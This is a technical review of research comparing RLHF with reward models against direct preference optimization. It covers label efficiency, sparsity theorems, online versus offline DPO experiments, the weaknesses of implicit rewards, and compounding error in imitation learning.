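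If the reward model and the policy have equal dimensions and use the same features, both methods fit the same regression and, at the same $\beta$, arrive at the same policy. The different powers of $n$ must come from the proofs, not the methods. The formulas also do not establish Nika and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF has the smaller loss when $n$ is below $d$, which they say is usual for large language models. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 point. With fewer comparisons than features, both formulas give more than 1 (for any $\beta$ up to 1), so neither narrows the range of possible losses.

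The remaining dependence on dimensions favors a reward model that is smaller than the policy, but it can't explain why a reward model would need fewer labels than a policy of the same size.

### A reward that depends on few features

Shi and colleagues constructed a task where the models are the same size and DPO still needs more labels. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. A vector $\psi(a)$ of $d$ features describes the first token, and another vector $\psi(a,b)$ of the same length describes the second token in context. The true reward is

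$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\big[u^\top\psi(a)+\psi_1(a,b)\big]$$

where $u$ has only $k$ non-zero entries and $\psi_1$ is the first feature of the second token. That feature has a special form:

$$\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+v^\top\psi(a)$$

The vector $v$ can have non-zero entries everywhere, so this single feature carries information about all the features of the first token.

The reward model takes $\psi_1(a,b)$ as an input, so it gets the contribution of $v$ without learning it and only has to learn $u$, which is sparse. The policy cannot get this contribution the same way, because the first token is already fixed when it chooses $b$. The term $v^\top\psi(a)$ is then the same for every possible $b$ and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The policy has to account for the term when choosing the first token, by giving higher probability to tokens for which $v^\top\psi(a)$ is high. Its correct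 weights for the first token are therefore $u+v$, and in general all $d$ of them matter.

Both methods get the correct weights for the second token in advance, which leaves only the first token's weights to estimate. The theorem then compares the average squared error in reward differences over the training pairs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(\hat r(y_w^{(i)})-\hat r(y_l^{(i)})\big)-\big(r^*(y_w^{(i)})-r^*(y_l^{(i)})\big)\Big]^2$$

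This error shrinks as $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and as $d/n$ for DPO. The theorem relies on results about sparse rewards that Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) proved in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They point out that a comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Picking out 10 relevant features from 4,096 takes about 98 bits, so a learner that knows the reward is sparse could in principle manage with far fewer than 4,096 comparisons, while one that has to estimate 4,096 unrelated weights could not.

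Both errors are inversely proportional to $n$, so their ratio is how many times as many comparisons DPO needs for the same error. The table uses $d=4096$, a common width for the last layer of a mid-sized language model, and leaves out all constants. Its last column uses the slightly lower rate of $k\log(d/k)/n$, which Yao and colleagues proved to be the best possible.

| Relevant features $k$ | Share of $d$ | DPO's extra need, using $k\log d$ | DPO's extra need, using $k\log(d/k)$ |
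|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24% | 49 times | 68 times |
| 172 | 4.2% | 2.9 times | 7.5 times |
| 307 | 7.5% | 1.6 times | 5.1 times |

The advantage is large only if the reward is extremely sparse. Shi and colleagues support their sparsity assumption with a figure of 4.2% to 7.5% from Yao and colleagues, and at that level the theorem's rate puts DPO at a disadvantage of less than a factor of three. Constants could easily change that ratio. In a standard case where the weights, features and noise all have unit scale, the upper bound that Yao and colleagues prove for the sparse learner has a leading constant of about 1,300. Such constants are usually far too pessimistic, but they make it unwise to treat a factor of two or three as a prediction.

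Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B, added a new last layer with 2,048 inputs, and trained that layer with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. The figure of 4.2% to 7.5% is the share of the layer's weights that stayed nonzero. On rm-static, a public dataset of human comparisons, the share was about 4.5% with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. On a second dataset, SHP, it rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. They weakened the penalty as the data grew, so the figure partly reflects the penalty's strength and is also not a measurement of how sparse human preferences are. More data might have raised it further.

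### What the theorem requires

To reach the rate of $k\log d/n$, the reward learner has to find the best-fitting weights with at most $k$ non-zero entries. In general this means trying every set of $k$ features. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 4,096, and each needs its own regression. Yao and colleagues call this search computationally intractable and analyse it as a theoretical benchmark.

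Developers normally train reward models by minimising the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't favour sparse weights. The standard guarantee for this method is $d/n$, the same as for DPO. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model *can* exploit a simple reward when DPO can't, but not that reward models trained in the usual way do so.

A practical alternative is to penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an $\ell_1$ penalty). The resulting problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly, and $k$ needn't be known beforehand. But the theorem's rate for this method is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which falls much more slowly than $d/n$ as $n$ grows. It is lower than $d/n$ only while $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 200,000 comparisons in the example with 10 relevant features. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2\log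 d$, or about 140 million comparisons. At that point the rate for the $\ell_1$ method is about 26 times as high as DPO's. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't show an advantage for any reward model that a developer could train in practice.

Rescaling the features weakens this objection. Yao and colleagues also prove a fast rate of $k\log d/n$ for the $\ell_1$ method if the comparisons vary enough along every relevant direction in feature space. They require variation of at least one half, but Shi and colleagues assume variation of order $1/d$, which is far too small. The scale of the features is arbitrary, however. Multiplying every feature by $\sqrt d$ and dividing every weight by $\sqrt d$ leaves all predictions unchanged and raises the variation to a level that no longer shrinks with $d$. The fast rate should then apply, up to constants, and the practical method would beat DPO in this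 construction. The published theorem uses only the slow rate, so it doesn't establish this.

The need for an enormous dataset is harder to remove. The construction limits the total size of the weights, and with variation of order $1/d$, any estimate within that limit has a squared error of order $1/d$ at most, even if it ignores the labels. An error of $d/n$ is larger than this when $n$ is below $d^2$, about 17 million comparisons in the example, so DPO's error cannot be that large there. The rate that makes DPO look inefficient therefore applies only with far more comparisons than the thousands in the experiments below.

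The theorem's result for the final policy is weaker too. Shi and colleagues bound the shortfall on the penalised objective by $\sqrt{k\log d/n}\cdot\sqrt d$ for two-stage RLHF with the intractable search, and prove that DPO's can be at least of order $d^2/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 4,096, and again without constants, the RLHF bound is smaller than the DPO bound between about 140 million and 830 million comparisons. Above that range the bounds no longer separate the methods, though a sharper proof might extend the range. With the slow rate for the $\ell_1$ method, the bounds don't separate RLHF from DPO wherever DPO's lower bound holds.

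The construction is artificial in some ways. In the training data both tokens of each response are the same, so raters compare $aa$ with $a'a'$. The main theorems cover only two-token responses, although Shi and colleagues argue that the intuition carries over to longer ones. The lower bound also treats $v$ as unknown to DPO, but a learner could compute it from the features and the reference policy. The learner could then subtract $v$ and search for the sparse $u$, as in reward-model training. This would mean fitting the reward first and then converting it into a policy, which is close to the two-stage method.

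### Experiments that vary the number of labels

Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on PKU-SafeRLHF, using one set of labels for the better answer overall and another for the safer answer. Each set had 9,000 training pairs, from which they took subsets of 1,000 or more. They trained the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large either with DPO or as a reward model, then compared the learned reward with DPO's implicit reward. The learned reward did better than DPO's as the number of comparisons fell, on both sets of labels.

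All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, so DPO did not do worse simply because it failed to fit the labels. But both methods used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits a new scoring layer may not suit a policy. The researchers say they did not tune such settings extensively. They also trained the reward model for six passes instead of three on the full set of safety labels to raise its training accuracy, but this doesn't affect the results on the smaller datasets, where the gap appeared.

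The reward models in this test used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the sparse estimators in the theorem can't explain the result. The cause may still be related, since gradient descent on a large network could find a simple reward more easily than a complicated policy, even without a sparsity penalty. The experiment supports the claim that the reward is easier to learn than the policy, but it doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason.

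The test also didn't include training a policy against the reward models trained on only 1,000 comparisons, so it doesn't show how many labels two-stage RLHF needs to produce a good policy. A reward model can rank stored answers better than DPO's implicit reward and still give inaccurate rewards to a policy that produces different answers.

Yao and colleagues tested sparsity more directly, by training reward models with and without the $\ell_1$ penalty. In simulations with 100 features, the penalty reduced the error most when few features mattered and comparisons were scarce. With the frozen Llama model, it raised accuracy on unseen pairs by at least 3% on rm-static, and it helped at every dataset size they tried on both datasets. When they trained the whole network instead, the gain shrank to 0.9% for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Developers normally train the whole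 network, so an explicit sparsity penalty probably saves them few labels. These experiments compare reward models only with each other, and the paper leaves extending the method to DPO for future work.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Both experiments used the pairs that came with the datasets. With either route, a developer who pays for labels can choose which pairs to send to raters. In a logistic regression, a label's information about a reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the rater prefers the first response. This equals 0.25 for an even match and about 0.045 when one response's reward is three points higher, so estimating the larger gap with the same precision takes about 5.5 times as many labels. Either a reward model or DPO's implicit reward can supply the estimate of $p$ used to pick the pairs, without extra labels.

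Evenly matched pairs are not always the best choice, however, and the PILAF sampler is designed to favour uneven ones. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. At $\beta=0.1$, Shi and colleagues judged PILAF so close to ordinary sampling from the policy that they used ordinary sampling in their online experiments.

Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose which clips people compare. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this gave worse results than choosing clips at random.

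## Why can a reward model fitted to the same data still improve the policy?

A reward model that ranks stored answers well is useful only if it leads to a better policy. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues tested this by fitting a reward model to the same pairs that DPO had already trained on, and it improved the DPO policy further. By the data-processing argument, the reward model cannot add information about the raters, so the gain must have another explanation.

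### A comparison with one dataset and one optimiser

Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries, then trained the resulting checkpoint with offline DPO on about 93,000 human preference pairs. They also trained the reward model on those pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

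In online DPO, the hybrid method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model picked the best and worst. The policy generated all the summaries in one batch before training began, so "online" here means one round of fresh samples. Online and offline DPO used the same settings, and using DPO for both avoided the usual complication that one method runs PPO and the other doesn't. The researchers also spent a long time tuning offline DPO, which scored well above earlier published results.

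GPT-4o compared the final policies' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The win rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
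| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the difference. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate was about six points higher at both model sizes. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO beat a second offline pass by about seven points. Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because a win rate measured on 600 posts has a sampling error of about two points.

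This is an advantage in label efficiency only. Online DPO needed about 2.3 million rollouts (25 summaries for each of 93,000 pairs), while offline DPO needed none.

### Fresh samples and the pull of the reference policy

Perhaps feedback on a policy's own outputs is more useful than feedback on other models' outputs. Tang and colleagues came to this view in 2024 after testing several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback on the new summaries adds no information, because the reward model learned it from the old pairs. With a reward model and enough computing power, one could also calculate the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from finished responses.

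They also prove that fresh samples add nothing in one related method. SPIN is a form of self-play that treats example answers as winners and the policy's own samples as losers. In a version with a linear loss, the samples' average contribution to the update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The sum is always one, so its gradient is zero, and on average the method does the same thing as supervised fine-tuning. But neither this proof nor the information argument shows that samples ranked by a reward model are useless to gradient descent.

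Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Its penalty acts only on the stored pairs, so nothing directly stops it from moving probability to responses missing from the dataset. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods need better coverage for this reason. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it. In earlier experiments, adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to offline DPO didn't fully close the gap, and SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.

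They add that their online and offline runs used the same penalty. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the penalty applies to whatever pairs the policy trains on. In the online runs, those pairs were the policy's own summaries, which is where Song and colleagues argue the penalty is needed.

To check that the gains from online DPO weren't specific to GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers also measured how well each policy fitted the labelled data and added the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. A round of online DPO improved this total too. But because the total includes the KL penalty, better regularisation could again account for some or all of the improvement.

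### More prompts and narrower data

Both methods used the same optimiser, so the online runs didn't have a better algorithm. Redundant examples can still save computation, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. If fresh samples help in this way, more of them should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by having the policy summarise more posts from the fine-tuning dataset and ranking the results with the reward model, but the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against a benefit that keeps growing with the number of samples, though the original batch may already have provided whatever help there was.

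Reward models might also be better than policies at using varied data, but in an experiment on summaries, a reward model was still useful without it. In a maze, a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction, while a reward model only has to learn that raters prefer routes that reach the exit, which it can do from almost any collection of routes. For the experiment, the researchers replaced the human dataset with a much narrower one, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o picked the better one. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

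Another result from the same experiment fits less well with the researchers' explanation. When online DPO started from the fine-tuned model, it only matched offline DPO. They call this unsurprising, since the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But they also argue that the reward model's advantage comes from the task and should persist when the source of the data changes. Here the reward model helped only once the fresh samples came from a policy that had moved away from the one that wrote the dataset, as we would expect if fresh samples matter in themselves.

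### Ranking unfamiliar summaries

Reward models may give more accurate scores to responses unlike those in the dataset. To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer from the same checkpoint: an ordinary reward model, the sum of a policy's log-probabilities for the summary's tokens (without a reference policy), and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary reward model predicted the labels best and DPO's implicit reward worst.

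The researchers then used each scorer for best-of-N sampling, in which a policy generates N responses and the scorer picks one. As N grew, the scorers came out in the same order, on samples from both the fine-tuned model and the DPO policy. So the reward model ranks fresh samples better. But it also ranks pairs like those in its training data better, which an advantage on unfamiliar responses can't explain.

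Best-of-N sampling with DPO's implicit reward also raised the DPO policy's win rate. Fresh samples therefore helped somewhat even without a separate reward model, although the reward model ranked them much more accurately than the implicit reward did.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation called the generation-verification gap, which is that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is easier than drawing one up. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The extra difficulty for a policy is that it must judge unfinished responses, which is called the curse of the value function.

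This alone doesn't give the reward model an advantage in labels. Simple functions take fewer examples to learn when the learner searches only among simple functions, and here the reward model and the policy are nearly the same network. Swamy and colleagues therefore add an assumption, for which they cite a range of earlier work on deep learning: gradient descent on a large network finds simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Stage one then picks a reward from a set $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$ of relatively simple rewards, and stage two looks for the best policy for that reward. Together they search only the set

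$$\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})=\{\text{policies in }\Pi\text{ that are optimal for some }r\in\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}\}$$

Offline DPO searches all of $\Pi$, including policies that are optimal only for very complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if stage two is lossless, two-stage RLHF gives the same policy as direct training restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$. They don't know of a practical way to impose this restriction except by fitting a reward model first. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they conclude that two-stage training therefore needs less data than offline training.

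This is compatible with the data-processing argument, because fitting a reward model adds no information but favours simple accounts of what raters want. This bias makes up for having few labels if the true account is simple, but it should not help, and could do harm, if the true account is complicated.

The researchers varied the size of the reward model to test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's samples almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. For the smallest policy's samples, the largest reward model picked no better than the smallest. Making the policy larger improved the results. These findings are consistent with judging being simpler, but they would also appear if the number of labels limited all the reward models equally, or if all the reward models missed the same subtle aspects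 of quality.

### Removing the gap between judging and writing

If this explanation is right, the reward model should stop helping on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the final policies on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO with a reward model raised it by another 1.3 points to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for full-length summaries. However, a policy that writes only two words may produce many near-duplicates, particularly since the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words. The gain may therefore have been small because the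 reward model had few distinct summaries to choose from.

The other task made judging harder. The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one that the model can't see. A reward model would have to memorise the human summary of every post to apply this rule exactly, and a policy that had memorised them could write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and online DPO with a reward model scored 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so offline DPO could still improve after the first.

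The ROUGE-L result shows that whether fresh samples help depends on how they are labelled. It is less useful for explaining why good reward models help, because under almost any theory, a reward model that can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones will be useless.

The researchers also trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the human dataset. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points throughout, which is wider than the six points in their main results. If the reward model's advantage is that it needs fewer labels, the gap should eventually close as labels accumulate. The researchers suggest that determining the policy would take far more labels than the dataset contains. That is possible, but we would also expect a constant gap if the cause were optimisation or regularisation and had little to do with the number of labels.

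### Sensitivity to wording

A separate question is why DPO's implicit reward ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model does. Swamy and colleagues also attribute this to the gap between judging answers and writing them. They reason that an implicit reward is defined by a policy, so learning it should be as hard as learning to write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this explanation is wrong.

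They prove that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's chance of producing a right answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of one point and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a model that initially produced a right answer once in a trillion attempts would still need about 45 million. An answer can have a high implicit reward and still be extremely unlikely because the implicit reward measures changes in probability relative to the reference policy.

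They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but no fast general method for finding them is known. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and an ordinary reward model 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a valid route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them, although one artificial task isn't enough to show that the two never interfere.

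Razin and colleagues instead blame the way an implicit reward depends on individual tokens. Let $h_y$ be the vector in which the network represents a prompt and a response $y$. If we keep these vectors fixed and take one training step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$, the reward model's score for another response $\bar y$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\,h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

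where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. The score rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Language models tend to represent answers with similar meanings by similar vectors, so a paraphrase of the winner usually gains as well.

The corresponding formula for the implicit reward also depends on whether the two responses contain the same tokens. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so making "yes" more likely at the start of an answer makes alternatives such as "sure" less likely. Training on one good answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of another that means the same thing.

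When each response is a single token and the representations are fixed, a training pair changes only the output weights of its two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original weights, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the accuracy on such pairs is 50%. A reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations are good enough.

To test this with all the weights free to change, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on prompts asking whether they agreed with a statement. Four agreeing answers were labeled as preferred and four disagreeing answers as rejected. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

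The difference was smaller on ordinary datasets. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, which contains chat comparisons, or RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
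| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward model remained more accurate than the implicit reward when the wording changed but the topic stayed the same. When models trained on chat had to judge maths and code, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate, so reward models aren't better on every kind of unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. During policy training, the prompts usually stay similar while the policy's wording changes, which is closer to the conditions that favour reward models. But these tests measured accuracy on existing pairs, and the researchers didn't train policies with either kind of reward.

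They also found that reward models spread out the scores of different answers more, which makes reinforcement learning easier. But this can't explain the summarisation results, because online DPO used only the order of the scores.

### Using a reward model without fresh samples

A reward model can also improve offline training, without the policy generating anything. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, use one to replace the all-or-nothing label on each stored pair with a probability. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded winner, and let $\hat p$ be the probability from the reward model. The loss for each pair is

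$$-q\log p_\theta-(1-q)\log(1-p_\theta),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0$, training fits the policy to the reward model's probabilities. If the reward model gives the winner a 60% chance, the loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap is about 0.41. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing the gap wider, however close the two responses were.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. They relabelled the pairs with a larger reward model, built on Mistral-7B, and used that model as the true reward for evaluation. The policy and the learned reward model both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B checkpoint.

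They compared iterative DPO with offline DPO and with their own method. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, using the learned reward model to label fresh samples. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts and trained on the best and worst. Each win rate below is the average of two, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

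| Method | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DPO with soft labels from the reward model | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO with the reward model | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

Soft labels produced half of iterative DPO's advantage in win rate and about a third of its advantage in true reward, so the reward model's judgments were useful even on pairs that already had labels. The other half of the win-rate advantage presumably came from fresh samples, a choice among eight responses and repeated updates, which only iterative DPO had. Iterative DPO was still nearly five points ahead, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. The labels in this comparison had no deliberately added errors, and iterative DPO lost its lead when label noise was heavy.

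Soft labels help partly because individual labels are random. If 60% of raters would prefer the first answer, a single label still puts the preference at 100% for one answer. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs to estimate the 60%. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on the true probabilities makes the loss no more variable than training on single labels, and usually less. A fitted reward model has its own errors, so the benefit depends on its accuracy.

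Merely making the labels less certain didn't help. Two existing methods that soften every label by the same amount had average win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%, both below ordinary DPO. Soft labels from an implicit reward also produced a worse policy than soft labels from the reward model. The reward model predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit reward did and was better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

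Zhang and colleagues think a reward model fitted to the same data can still improve the policy because it is less flexible than the policy. The reward model's final layer has one weight for each of the $d$ numbers in the network's representation of a response, while the policy's final layer has $d$ weights for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and $d=2{,}560$, the final layer has 2,560 weights in the reward model and 128 million in the policy.

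When both models were trained on randomly flipped preference labels, the implicit model memorised the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than guessing. This shows that the same training procedure can fit noise much more easily through an implicit reward. A large enough reward model could probably memorise the labels too, through its other layers, if it were trained for longer.

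### Telling the explanations apart

All these researchers attribute at least part of the gap to reward models learning more useful judgments from the same labels. Swamy and colleagues think this happens only on tasks where the reward is simpler than the best policy. Razin and colleagues think it depends on how the network calculates a score, as do Zhang and colleagues. The random-label test supports the second view, because the two models behaved differently even though random labels don't reflect any simple reward. But the ability to memorise noise might have little effect on a policy trained with real labels. Razin and colleagues also allow that the gap between judging and writing answers could affect the policies, even if it doesn't explain how accurately an implicit reward ranks answers.

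A task with one-word answers would be a good test of the two explanations. According to Swamy and colleagues, a reward model should have no advantage there, because the policy has nothing to plan. According to Razin and colleagues, it should have a large advantage if the test includes good answers whose words never appeared in training. The results on two-word summaries don't show which explanation is right, because the training set was large and probably contained most of the words the policy needed. An experiment could keep some words out of the training pairs and check whether the reward model then improves the policy. Another could add paraphrases of every training answer to a full-length task. DPO should then catch up if wording is the problem, but most of the gap should remain if writing is harder to learn than judging.

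Another useful experiment would separate the effects of fresh samples and the reward model. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model on stored pairs with a reward model on fresh pairs, but their main results don't include DPO on fresh pairs ranked by its own implicit reward. The best-of-N results suggest that such a run would improve on offline DPO. The closer it came to online DPO with a reward model, the more of that method's gain over offline DPO would be due to fresh samples rather than the reward model's better judgments.

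## Do errors compound when a policy learns only from fixed data?

Errors can compound when a policy learns only from fixed data, and proofs from robotics and control theory show how quickly. Only part of that argument applies to language models, which choose among discrete tokens and use the same network at every step. A related but more important problem is that DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so training can shift probability to other responses, good or bad, without increasing the loss.

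### How small mistakes add up

The idea of compounding error comes from imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. In the SPO paper, Swamy and colleagues illustrate the risk with a racing car. The expert always stays near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain no other positions. A policy trained on them drifts a little, reaches a position that isn't in its training data, makes a bigger mistake there and soon spins out of control.

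Ross and Bagnell put a bound on this cost in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose a task has $T$ steps worth up to one point each, and the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of the expert's route. In the worst case it never gets back on track and earns nothing more. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $T-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

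$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{T,\ \varepsilon T^2\}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=100$, the bound is 1 point and the exact sum is about 0.5. With $T=1{,}000$, the sum is about 48, so the policy loses almost a hundred times as much on a task ten times as long.

Interactive training can give a bound that grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the policy acts and the expert says what they would have done in every state it reaches. The error rate $\varepsilon$ then applies to the states the policy reaches, including those that follow a mistake. If one wrong action loses at most $\mu$ points when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected loss is at most $\mu\varepsilon T$. With $\mu=1$ and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.01 points, compared with 1 point for behaviour cloning.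 But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, $\mu$ is close to $T$ and the two bounds are about the same.

### Harder cases

Rajaraman and colleagues show that interaction doesn't help in the worst case. For tasks with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, they prove that every learner loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$ on some task, even if it can query the expert while learning. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. The difficulty is that the learner has no data on what the expert would do, or where any action leads, in states it never visited in training.

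Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error can increase exponentially with $T$, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance fade by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Copying the expert closely in one system destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a system, behaviour cloning eventually went further off course than applying no control at all.

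The result applies to smooth policies that are deterministic or add a fixed kind of random noise, regardless of how they learn from the demonstrations. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or use more complicated randomness can avoid exponential error growth, as can behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that uses only demonstrations avoids exponential growth.

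Language models don't face this exponential growth, because their actions are discrete. A policy can choose exactly the same token as the expert, but it can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle. For discrete actions, the classical quadratic bound is the worst case.

### Why longer texts may not need more demonstrations

Even the quadratic bound may be too pessimistic for text. The usual guarantee for behaviour cloning says that $n$ demonstrations reduce the error rate per step to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Longer demonstrations contain more actions but don't improve this rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a better result by analysing the logarithmic loss, which is the standard next-token loss for language models. Summing the log-probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration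 gives the log-probability of the whole demonstration, so this loss fits entire trajectories. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length $T$ doesn't appear.

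The proof uses the probability that the expert and the copy disagree anywhere in a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. Once they disagree, the total loss is at most $R$, however many mistakes the copy makes later.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, since a policy that errs with probability 0.0001 per step can still lose half a point in 100 steps. But a fixed number of demonstrations now limits the error over the whole trajectory, so if the task is twice as long, the typical error per step is about half as large. This holds because the policy uses the same weights at every step. The learners in Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case may need a different rule for each step, so a longer task also gives them more to learn. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared weights, interactive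 training can't improve on their bound in general, even when every mistake is easy to correct.

Human writers aren't deterministic, which weakens the result. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed to match an expert whose choices are random can again grow with $T^2$, and interactive training doesn't prevent this growth in general. But a rater normally judges a finished answer as a whole. If the rater's scores have a fixed range, the loss is at most of order $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, whatever the answer's length.

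Foster and colleagues also tested behaviour cloning on a simulated walker and an Atari game. With total reward on a fixed scale, the loss relative to the expert didn't grow as the tasks got longer. In simplified text generation experiments, the loss also depended little on length, although the pattern was less clear.

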